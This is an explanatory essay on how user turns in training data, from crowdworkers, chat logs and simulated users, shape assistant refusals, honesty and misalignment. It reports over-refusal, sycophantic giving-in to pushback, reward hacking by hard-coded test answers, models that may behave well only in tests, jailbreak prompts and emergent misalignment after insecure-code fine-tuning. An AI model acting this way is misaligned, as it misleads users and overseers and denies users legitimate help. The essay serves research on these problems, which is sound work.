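# How the simulated user side of training dialogues shapes assistant values

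## What user turns are and where they come from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that predict how a piece of text continues. Developers turn them into assistants by training them further on dialogues. A dialogue alternates between user turns, which are messages from the person who wants something, and assistant turns, which are the replies. Paid workers write many of the user turns in training dialogues, others come from old chat logs, and in some cases a second language model writes them.

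In the first user turn of a training dialogue, someone might write that they doubled their blood pressure tablets, now feel dizzy, and suppose this is normal. The assistant replies in its first turn that dizziness can be a sign of too high a dose and that they should call a pharmacist or doctor before taking more. In the second user turn, the user objects that their brother, a nurse, thinks it is fine. In its second turn, the assistant keeps to its advice and gives the reason.

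Both replies are good. A developer with a million such dialogues, all with good replies, could still choose the users. They could be mostly polite or mostly abusive. Most could accept the first answer, or most could argue, and perhaps a tenth could try to trick the assistant into something harmful. The user-side distribution is how often each kind of user, request, tone and tactic occurs. If the assistant's replies stay good, does this distribution matter? The answer bears on when the finished assistant complies, when it refuses and whether it tells the truth.

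### How a dialogue enters training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given replies. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity to minimize as the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the user's prompt, y is the reply in the data and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that reply. In a longer dialogue, x is the whole conversation so far. The model receives the user's words only as context, and training scores only the reply.

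Preference optimization works on pairs of replies to the same x, of which someone has marked one as better. Call the better reply y_w and the worse one y_l. A widely used version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes the average of

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, β is a scaling constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training aims to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. Both replies answer the same user turn, so the user turns determine which situations the comparisons cover.

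In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own reply, a grader returns a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The grader may be a reward model fitted to human choices between pairs of replies, or a language model with a scoring guide. The user can also be a model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user has a goal that the assistant cannot see, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The two models converse for up to five exchanges. Two judge models that can see the goal then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward. User turns are no longer fixed text, because the simulated user responds to what the assistant has just written.

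### Where the user turns come from

Crowdworkers wrote the user turns for a well-known early dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They chatted with models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At each step, a worker wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued from the chosen one. Some conversations asked for ordinary help with questions, documents and plans, while others tried to provoke harmful replies. When the researchers vetted their workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, and the researchers kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the whole Anthropic dataset came from 143 users and averaged 18.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user turn.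 Such data contain many short, literate requests in English but few of the long pasted documents that real users send.

A red-team corpus gathers dialogues or prompts that people wrote to draw harmful replies from a model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers, about 50 of whom wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying; self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were rarer. Some workers, whose pay depended on the number of conversations, reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. The corpus also lacks role-play attacks, in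 which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's own staff had found that these worked.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) gathered about a million real conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the chats. OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies sexual, violent, hateful and similar text, flags 6.05% of the user turns, and 88.5% of the toxic ones are sexual. By contrast, discrimination and hate speech are the most common categories in the red-team corpus, though the two teams used different labels. Real misuse is also repetitive. One jailbreak, a ready-made prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards, circulated online as "Narotica" and occurs 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users.

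Logs also differ in what people ask for. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or similar assistance and 6.7% with one about code. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots, most questions concern software. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had chosen to share by public link. Seeking information was the most common purpose there, at 39.6% of requests averaged over five chatbots. Differences in who uses each service explain some of this variation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that an anonymous service attracted people with toxic requests. Shared links probably have the opposite effect, since few people publish a conversation that embarrasses them. The same log can also change between releases. By Yan and colleagues' count,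 a later WildChat release has 3.2 million conversations, with fewer exchanges in each (1.61, down from 2.54) and almost 2,000 tokens per user turn, up from about 300.

Language models can write the requests as well. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 handwritten tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six handwritten and two model-written, had it write new ones, and discarded any that overlapped too closely with an existing task. This gave 52,445 instructions averaging 15.9 words. In a sample of 200, an expert judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the outputs to be correct. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the method for *Alpaca* and had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write both the 52,000 instructions and the replies. Users of this sort are almost never toxic, and they cannot object to an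 answer because every dialogue ends after one exchange.

The figures below compare several datasets, including OpenAssistant, which contains dialogues written by volunteers and other contributors. An exchange is one user turn with its reply. The numbers for Anthropic's data come from Zheng and colleagues, those for ShareChat from Yan and colleagues, and the rest from Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source of user turns | Source of replies | Exchanges per dialogue | Tokens per user turn | User turns flagged |
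|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful/harmless | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | 2.3 | 18.9 | no figure |
| OpenAssistant | Contributors | Contributors | 2.34 | 33.4 | 0.53% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 1.00 | 19.7 | 0.01% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website visitors | 25 models, mostly open ones | 2.02 | 69.8 | 3.08% |
| WildChat (2024) | Users of a free service | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 2.54 | 295.6 | 6.05% |
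| ShareChat | People who shared links | Five commercial chatbots | 4.62 | 135.0 | 2.9% |

A simulated user, unlike a stored request, can react to the assistant's reply. The common kind is a role-played simulator, an assistant model instructed to act as a user and pursue some goal. Suh and colleagues also try two refinements. One takes the opening message from a real log and has the model continue, and the other adds a persona drawn at random from a pool, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses much fuller profiles, with over 25 attributes such as grammar, message length and style of feedback, because plain role-played users were too wordy and too polite. The Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* argues that assistant training itself suppresses the breadth and ambiguity of real users.

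The alternative is to fine-tune a user model. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) do this in *Flipping the Dialogue* by reversing the roles in WildChat. Given a summary of the human's goal and the conversation so far, their model learns to write the human's next message, or to signal the end of the conversation where the human stopped writing. Such a model presumably has the biases of the chat logs it was trained on, so one trained on WildChat should produce many requests for fiction.

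### How researchers measure an assistant's values

"Values" in this literature means regularities in what a model writes and does. Nobody has to settle whether the model believes anything.

The most familiar measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Researchers measure it on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that declines everything has a perfect record on the harmful ones but is useless. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they asked several models to label toxic messages for content moderation. Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly all of the tasks and scored zero. The larger Llama-2-13B-chat did best of six models on 50 jailbreak conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a reply in 16% of them, compared with 74% for a version of Alpaca.

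A flagged reply is only a proxy for compliance, since a classifier that looks for toxic wording can miss dangerous instructions written in a calm tone. Human judgment is also unreliable here. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate whether an attack had succeeded, the raters' agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

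Experimenters test honesty under pressure with pushback, a user turn that disputes or criticizes the previous answer. They ask a question with a known answer, have the user disagree, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Giving in this way is one form of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Experimenters also need to count how often the model corrects a wrong answer after a fair objection, because otherwise a model that never changes its mind would look honest.

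Contested questions have no agreed answer, so Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's stance on them. They ask the model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sample five replies to each. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each reply supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's "value" on immigration, for example, is the averages of these probabilities over all the immigration questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. The method does not check whether a reply's facts are right.

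Honeypot scenarios test whether a model misbehaves when it comes across a tempting opportunity during a task, for instance a way to fake a test result while apparently unobserved. The experimenter records how often the model misbehaves. If the model recognizes the scenario as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, the result is hard to interpret because the model may behave well only in tests.

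### Users, replies and graders change together

If a model trained on Alpaca and one trained on WildChat differ in one of these measures, the users may not be the cause, because nearly everything else about the datasets differs too. Different models wrote the replies, which average 441 tokens in WildChat and 65 in Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues compared the two datasets and think the neutral stances that models pick up from WildChat probably come from GPT-3.5's cautious replies, which would make them an effect of the assistant's side.

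The same problem arises within a single log. Yan and colleagues scored the toxicity of both sides of each conversation and found that the two rise together on all five chatbots, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. A developer who filters out abusive users therefore also removes many of the most toxic replies, and cannot tell which removal changed the trained model's behavior.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to varying the replies alone. They fine-tuned the same base model on two subsets of conversations from their site, one with replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and one with replies from open models that users had voted for. The model trained on the first subset scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (6.03 against 5.86 out of 10), and they attributed the difference to the quality of the answers. That is plausible, but the two subsets also had different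 prompts, and the first contained 33 million tokens while the second contained 19 million. The test also measured ability, so the result has no direct bearing on refusal or honesty.

In Anthropic's preference data, the worker's task determined which reply continued the conversation. Workers with ordinary requests chose the more helpful reply at each step, so the conversation improved as it went on. Workers on the red-teaming task chose the more harmful one, so a hostile user usually appears in the data alongside an assistant that has already behaved badly. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise having workers choose the better reply in both tasks.

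In RL, the simulated user's effect can also be hard to separate from the grader's. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user can also supply the reward, so replacing the user replaces the grader too. Suh and colleagues avoid this by changing only the simulator and keeping the judges, the scoring guide and the initial assistant the same. No RL experiment of this kind can hold the assistant's replies constant, because the assistant writes them in response to each simulated user.

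## Why user turns can shape the assistant when only its replies are trained

Supervised fine-tuning scores only the assistant's replies, so it can seem that the users do not matter as long as the replies are good. The loss L, the average of −log π(y | x) over the training prompts x, shows why they still can. Sort the prompts into situations s, such as "the user disputes a correct answer", and the same loss becomes a weighted average:

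L = Σ p(s) · L(s)

Here the weight p(s) is the share of prompts that fall into situation s, and L(s) is the average loss on the replies given there. Together, the weights form the user-side distribution. If a tenth of the prompts are objections, the replies to objections supply a tenth of the terms in the loss. If no prompts are objections, p(s) is zero for that situation, and the model can respond to objections in any way without raising the loss.

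With unlimited capacity and training time, a model could minimize the loss L(s) in every situation that occurs in training, and it would not matter how often each one occurred. Real fine-tuning is short, and the same parameters produce every reply, so an update that improves replies to common kinds of users can worsen replies to rare ones. The frequency of each kind of user therefore matters to some degree, but the largest difference is probably between including a few users of a given kind and including none.

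The prompts also determine which features of the prompt x can explain the reply y. Several rules may produce the same replies on all the training prompts, and those rules have the same loss.

### Refusing the rude and refusing the harmful

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 dialogues. The assistant refuses 100 requests, all rude and harmful, and answers the other 900, all polite and harmless. The rules "refuse rude requests" and "refuse harmful requests" both fit these data perfectly. The developer then adds the last two rows of this table.

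| Dialogues | Manner | Request | Reply | "Refuse the rude" | "Refuse the harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | polite | harmless | answer | fits | fits |
| 100 | rude | harmful | refusal | fits | fits |
| 50 (added) | rude | harmless | answer | error | fits |
| 50 (added) | polite | harmful | refusal | error | fits |

The "refuse the rude" rule now makes 100 errors. If a model follows either rule with 99% confidence, its average loss is about 0.43 under the rudeness rule and 0.01 under the harm rule, so training strongly favors the harm rule. The replies are equally sensible in both versions of the dataset, which differ only in how they combine manner and request.

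The added dialogues defeat the rule, but they do not make rudeness irrelevant. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how much influence such a cue keeps. They assume that content and cue are independent of each other among texts with the same correct label, and that the model has learned the training frequencies exactly. The model's log-odds for a label are then the log-odds from the content alone plus a constant for the cue:

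λ(cue) = log [ P(cue | label 1) / P(cue | label 0) ]

The constant is zero only if the cue is equally common under both labels. In the enlarged dataset, 100 of the 150 refused requests are rude, against 50 of the 950 answered ones, so rudeness adds about 2.5 to the log-odds of refusal and politeness subtracts about 1.0. This makes no difference for a plainly harmful or plainly harmless request, because the content determines the response. But if the content alone would give a 50% chance of refusal, the chance becomes 93% for a rude user and 26% for a polite one. To make manner irrelevant in this model, the developer would need the same proportion of rude users among the refused and the answered requests, which takes many more than 100 extra dialogues.

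### Loss on the user's own words

All this assumes that training takes no loss on the user turns, which is the usual practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons: the model should learn to write answers rather than questions, and loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize them. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the general-purpose version of the Mellum 2 model trains on every assistant turn and nothing else. The reasoning version trains only on the final assistant turn of each example, so even the assistant's earlier replies serve only as context.

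Fine-tuning doesn't always train only on the assistant's replies. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and its fine-tuning hides tokens in both the prompt and the reply. Computing the loss only on the user turns produces a user simulator like the one Naous and colleagues built.

Experiments that add the user's words to the loss have had mixed results. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave prompt and reply tokens equal weight. This helped most when prompts were long and replies short, or when there were few examples. They attribute the gain to less overfitting, since the models had a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data. On tests of truthfulness, toxicity and ethical judgment, scores rose with four of seven training sets and fell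 with three. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried ten prompt weights between 0 and 1. The best weight was about 0.24 when replies were about a twelfth as long as prompts. When replies were three or eight times as long as prompts, they found no reliable relation between weight and performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a prompt-weight setting, with a default of 0.01, but dropped it in January 2024.

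Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for training on the user's words in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They trained 525 models, covering 35 combinations of prompt and reply loss weights for each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The standard reply-only loss never had the best average score, and the best combination beat it by 6.55% on average. The margin is less impressive than it sounds because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35 on the same benchmarks. Even if all 35 were equally good, we would expect the standard loss to come first in fewer than one of the 15 pairings. The better evidence is that training with loss on the prompts alone often improved instruction following over the base model.

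These studies mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and general helpfulness, not whether a model gives in when a user pushes back. They show that computing loss on user tokens is optional. The argument about rude and harmful requests does not depend on that loss, because the model processes the user's words before it predicts the reply.

Training only on replies can also change what a model predicts users will write. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used a message in which a user proposes one harmless and one harmful task, says a coin flip will decide between them, and stops just before giving the result. Pretrained models gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Most assistant models favored the outcome that led to the harmless task, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it a probability of about 83%. In OLMo 3.1 Instruct, whose checkpoints are public,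 this bias appeared during preference optimization on chat replies. It never appeared in a sister model whose preference pairs ranked the quality of reasoning.

Nguyen argues that the tilt follows the assistant's character and not the mix of users in its training data. If the model had simply learned from those data what users tend to want, the many malicious users in safety data should tilt the coin toward harm. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice also weakened or reversed the tilt in models that had a clear one, although the users in those data made ordinary, benign requests. Nguyen's conclusion seems right for this test. It means that a model's guesses about users don't reliably show what the users in its training data were like, but it leaves open how those users affected its replies.

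### When the request accounts for the reply

User turns can also matter when the training replies contain unwanted behavior, such as code that passes a test by cheating. In a second illustration, a logistic model gives the log-odds of the behavior as b + w·r, where r is 1 if the user asked for it and 0 otherwise. The bias b is the model's default and starts at −4, so the behavior initially appears about 2% of the time without a request. The weight w is the effect of asking.

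Training continues until the log-odds on the training prompts reach +4, a probability of 98%. If every training prompt contains the request, the loss −log σ(b + w) has the same slope in b as in w, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount. The test prompts don't contain the request, so only b affects the log-odds there.

| Training prompts | w at start | Log-odds at start | b after training | Behavior at test, no request |
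|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | irrelevant | −4 | +4 | 98% |
| Request, without effect at first | 0 | −4 | 0 | 50% |
| Request that works half the time | 4 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Request that nearly always works | 8 | +4 | −4 | 2% |

The replies are identical in all four rows. Without a request, b has to rise from −4 to +4 on its own. With a request and w starting at 0, the two parameters share the change, and b stops at 0. With w starting at 4, the request already covers half the distance, so b rises by only 2. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away", meaning that once one cause accounts for an observation, the observation is weaker evidence for any other cause. In the last three rows, however, a user who asks for the behavior at test time still gets it 98% of the time.

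Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a study in which such requests reduced several unwanted behaviors, state the idea more generally. Let the target be the level of the behavior in the training replies. Then

change in the default = k × (target − level the request already elicits before training)

The factor k measures how much of what the model learns with the request carries over to prompts without it. In the illustration, k is one half because half of every change goes to b. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for GPT-4.1 mini from 32 measurements on traits such as brevity and empathy, rated from 0 to 100. Their estimate was close to 1, and a little lower for large changes.

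The exact percentages in the table depend on an assumption about carry-over. If k were exactly 1 on the log-odds scale, the request that has no effect at first would give no protection, and b would rise to +4. The request that works half the time would leave the default at 50% instead of 12%. Only a request that already produces the behavior would fully protect the default. In either case, a request that works protects the default better than one that does not.

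### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning over several turns, the user influences which prompts occur at all. Write o_t for the conversation up to and including the user's t-th message, a_t for the assistant's reply and U for the probabilities of the user's messages. The probability of a whole conversation is

P = U(u_1) · π(a_1 | o_1) · U(u_2 | o_1, a_1) · π(a_2 | o_2) · …

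A basic RL method changes the assistant's parameters in the direction

E [ R · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | o_t) ]

where R is the reward for the conversation, ∇ is the slope with respect to those parameters and E is the average over conversations. The user's probabilities do not depend on the assistant's parameters, so U drops out of the sum, just as the user's tokens drop out of the fine-tuning loss. It remains in the average, because U helps to produce the conversations over which E runs.

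Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines the next state after each action. Simulators that role-play users tend to write predictable messages, which makes this function nearly deterministic. Real people, by contrast, rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

A predictable simulated user can severely narrow the range of conversations an assistant is trained on. In a conversation of five exchanges, the user responds to the assistant four times. If each response can be thanks, a clarification, an objection or a change of subject, there are 256 possible sequences. A simulated user who gives the most likely response 95% of the time will follow the same sequence in 81% of conversations. If this user objects 1% of the time, about 6 conversations in 10,000 will contain two or more objections, compared with about 1,800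 for a user who objects 20% of the time. An assistant trained with the first user gets almost no practice at holding a correct position through repeated pushback, however good the grader is.

Unlike a stored dataset, the conversation states seen in training also change as the assistant changes. If the simulated user thanks the assistant for any confident answer, the assistant can avoid difficult conversations by answering confidently, and training may never include a user who returns to report that the advice failed. Random user responses would not solve the problem, since they would fill training with exchanges that real people seldom have. The useful states are those that occur in real use, which fits the finding by Suh and colleagues that a fine-tuned user model produced a better assistant than a role-played one.

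### Predictions

The argument so far yields four predictions that experiments can check.

If the training dialogues lack some kind of user, the assistant's behavior toward such users should depend on chance or on how the model extrapolates. Adding users of a missing kind should then change the assistant more than adding the same number of a common kind. Dialogues used by Wichers and colleagues have such a gap, because the user proposes a solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem and is always right. The reply praises the user, correctly confirms the solution and works it through. A small Gemma model trained on these dialogues, with loss only on the replies, learned to confirm wrong solutions too. The praise may have contributed, so the absence of mistaken users may not be the whole cause.

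Spurious cues in the user's manner or wording should affect refusals when they correlate with harm in the training data, and breaking that correlation should reduce the effect even if the number of refusals stays the same. A keyword experiment by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, supports the first prediction. They took 256 harmful requests with replies that explained what was wrong, and added a stock refusal sentence only when the request contained one chosen word. After training with "shoot" as that word, the model complied with 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", such as questions about taking photographs, compared with 88% after training without the stock sentence. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% when any of the other words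 was.

If curt or harmful replies follow only hostile messages in training, the model should give such replies mainly to hostile users, and a test with polite users could miss them. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of dependence on context with harmless data in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on a single task, such as writing poems from titles, and the models kept to the training style only for requests similar to those in training. When asked for something very different, such as a recipe, the models mostly gave an ordinary answer.

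Training on a bad reply should damage the model's default behavior less when the user asked for that reply, because the request explains it away. The more strongly the request already elicits bad replies before training, the smaller the damage should be. Likewise, an honest answer teaches little if the prompt already ensures honesty, for instance because the user has asked for blunt criticism. The same answer should teach more if the user begs for praise and the untrained model would give in, because the model then starts further from the target. Training with difficult users would therefore strengthen honesty more per dialogue than training with easy ones, provided that the replies stay good and the lesson carries over.

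### The case for the replies

A rival view holds that most of fine-tuning's effect comes from the content of the replies. On this view, a pretrained model already connects requests with suitable answers, and fine-tuning mainly makes one style of answer more likely.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 1,030 replies with an empty prompt and comparing them with models trained on the full request-reply pairs. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B trained only on replies won 43.3% of comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. The base model could already match replies to requests. It gave the correct reply a higher probability than a reply to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did.

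An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, extended the test to refusal. They mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary replies and again left out every request. The resulting models refused harmful requests at rates approaching those of models trained on the pairs, although they needed more refusals in training. Over-refusal was about the same. This seriously challenges the rude-and-harmful illustration, since the models learned which requests to refuse without training on any user turns. But the refusals stated which safety rule the request would break. Explaining a refusal to help with a burglary reveals much of what the user asked, so the training data still contained some of the information in the user turns.

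Changing only the replies can also have a large effect. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of prompts with different versions of the refusals. XSTest, a test for over-refusal, includes harmless requests that look alarming. The model complied with 39% of them when trained on a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation, 71% when trained on the explanation alone, and 80% when the explanations named the requested action. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 5% or 6% on another. Even adding a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", before every explanation cut compliance on XSTest from 71% to 44%.

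Changing only the wording of refusals produced a large swing of 41 percentage points. But the experiment held the user turns constant, so it cannot show that they have little effect. In the keyword experiment, the stock sentence reduced compliance for a particular word because of the requests it accompanied, so the damage depended on both the user turns and the replies.

The rival view is most convincing for distinctions that pretraining already supplies, such as telling a harmful request from an ordinary one. It is weaker where the right reply depends on details of the conversation. An and colleagues found that models trained on the pairs met more of the individual requirements in a detailed request than models trained on replies alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 77% and 69%. The right response to an objection also depends on the conversation, since the same apology is right if the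 user has found an error and sycophantic if not. The two views differ most sharply over what happens when an experimenter rewrites only the requests and keeps every reply word for word. If the assistant learns nearly everything from the replies, this should hardly change it.

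## Experiments that keep the reply and change the request

Rewriting the requests while keeping the replies the same is the cleanest causal test of the user's side. Researchers train copies of the same model on two versions of the dialogues, and any difference between the copies beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the requests.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known test of this kind began as a control in a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant writes code with security holes that the user did not ask for and the assistant does not mention. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad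 examples.

In a second version of the requests, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. The wording and purpose vary between requests, but the replies are the same as in the original dataset. Models trained on this "educational" version showed no broad misalignment. Neither did models trained on the original requests with secure code as the replies.

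Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1. They asked each trained model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for, 100 times each, and a judge model scored the answers. It rated 57.7% of the answers misaligned after training on the plain requests and 0.2% after training on the educational requests. A repeat run on a larger selection of the same tasks gave 35.8% and 0.6%. The rate for the plain requests is evidently unstable, but the educational requests removed nearly all of the misalignment both times.

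This result rules out the strong form of the view that fine-tuning teaches only what is in the replies, but the replies still matter. When the requests are plain, replacing secure code with insecure code raises misalignment from near zero to more than a third of answers. Keeping the insecure code but making the requests educational brings misalignment back to near zero. The damage therefore requires both a bad reply and a request that gives no innocent reason for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request accounts for the insecure code without any malice by the assistant.

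The effect is not universal, because many models have no broad misalignment to prevent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code became misaligned in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were also the two largest models named in the excerpted results.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. The experimenter adds text asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leaves it out when testing the model. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues put the text in the user's message, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation.

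Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of flawed training data. The last column below gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behavior before training and how well the prompt protected against that behavior.

| Flawed replies | Model | Example of the added text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the visible test by hard-coding the answer | Qwen 2 7B base; Mixtral Instruct | Code "should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
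| Ratings of restaurant reviews that are high whenever the review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | 0.90 |
| Math answers that praise the user and confirm the user's solution | Gemma 2B Instruct | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | 0.69 |

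The method reduced the unwanted behavior in all four settings and mostly preserved the skill that the data also taught. In the coding setting, every training solution was a cheat, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the Qwen model solved more problems properly than before training. It had presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat by default. In the review setting, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C# code, worked much worse, so the benefit does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

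The correlations support the prediction that a request protects better if it already produces the behavior, though they are only moderate in two settings. The untrained Qwen 2 model is the one clear exception. No inoculation prompt made it cheat, because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but the prompts still protected it. This fits the logistic example better than a rule under which protection depends only on what the request elicits beforehand.

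Changing one word of a request can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in the math setting, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. Prompts asking for praise mostly failed to stop the model from confirming wrong solutions, though they reduced how much it praised the user. A request seems to protect against the particular behavior it names, and agreement and flattery seem to be separate behaviors even when every training reply contains both.

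Tan and colleagues showed this selectivity by training a small Qwen model on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always respond in Spanish", the model later answered in capitalized English 35% or 75% of the time, depending on which of two neutral prompts they used in testing. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish 96% to 100% of the time. Without either instruction, both combinations appeared 3% of the time or less. No training reply was in English or in lower case. Only the added instruction differed between training runs, so it determined which of the two traits the model kept by default.

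They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. "You are malicious" worked nearly perfectly, but "You are evil" was much less effective. A prompt stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, unlike a placebo of similar length and wording that mentioned only that users often ask for code.

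Another of their experiments suggests that a prompt works through what the model associates with it. They first taught a Qwen model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on German replies alone under the prompt "You are Alice". The model still spoke Spanish when addressed as Bob. When they skipped the first step, the model had not learned to expect German from Alice, and the same training made it speak German as Bob too.

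Describing the reply in the prompt can reduce the damage from training on it, even if the prompt doesn't ask for the behavior. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles. In one condition, each prompt included a label giving the article's actual slant, such as strongly conservative, and in another the labels were shuffled, so they were often wrong. The researchers then asked for unbiased writing and compared the answers to requests from opposite political sides. The model trained with accurate labels was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.4% for shuffled labels and 49.8% for no labels. The shuffled labels are a good control because they add the same kind of text to the prompt. But the model scored 82.0% before this training, so accurate labels prevented a little under half of the damage. The model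 that judged the answers also came from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, which could have affected the scores.

The educational control and the work by Wichers and colleagues changed the user turn, while Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt. Both kinds of text precede the reply, but models learn to give them different roles. In preliminary tests, Wichers and colleagues found that adding the text to the user's message worked better than adding it to the system prompt, because the model lost less of the skill it was meant to learn. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a variant that adds the text to the first user message and trains on every token, including the user's. This suppressed other traits in the same replies more strongly than training on the replies alone. System-prompt results are therefore good evidence about how context affects learning, but only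 indirect evidence about real users' messages.

### What remains after training

The educational request does not stop the model from learning to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational requests wrote it about as often as models trained on the plain requests, even when nobody asked for it. Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also kept writing it. That result is easier to explain, because the inoculation prompt describes malice and doesn't mention code. The educational users, however, asked for insecure code. If requesting a behavior in training simply kept the model from learning it, insecure code should have been the first behavior to disappear.

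This may be because the coding test used tasks much like those in training, so the task itself could prompt the habit. The inoculated models wrote insecure code less often on two other sets of programming problems. The request seems to have limited the behavior's spread from coding to other conversations without removing it from tasks like those in training.

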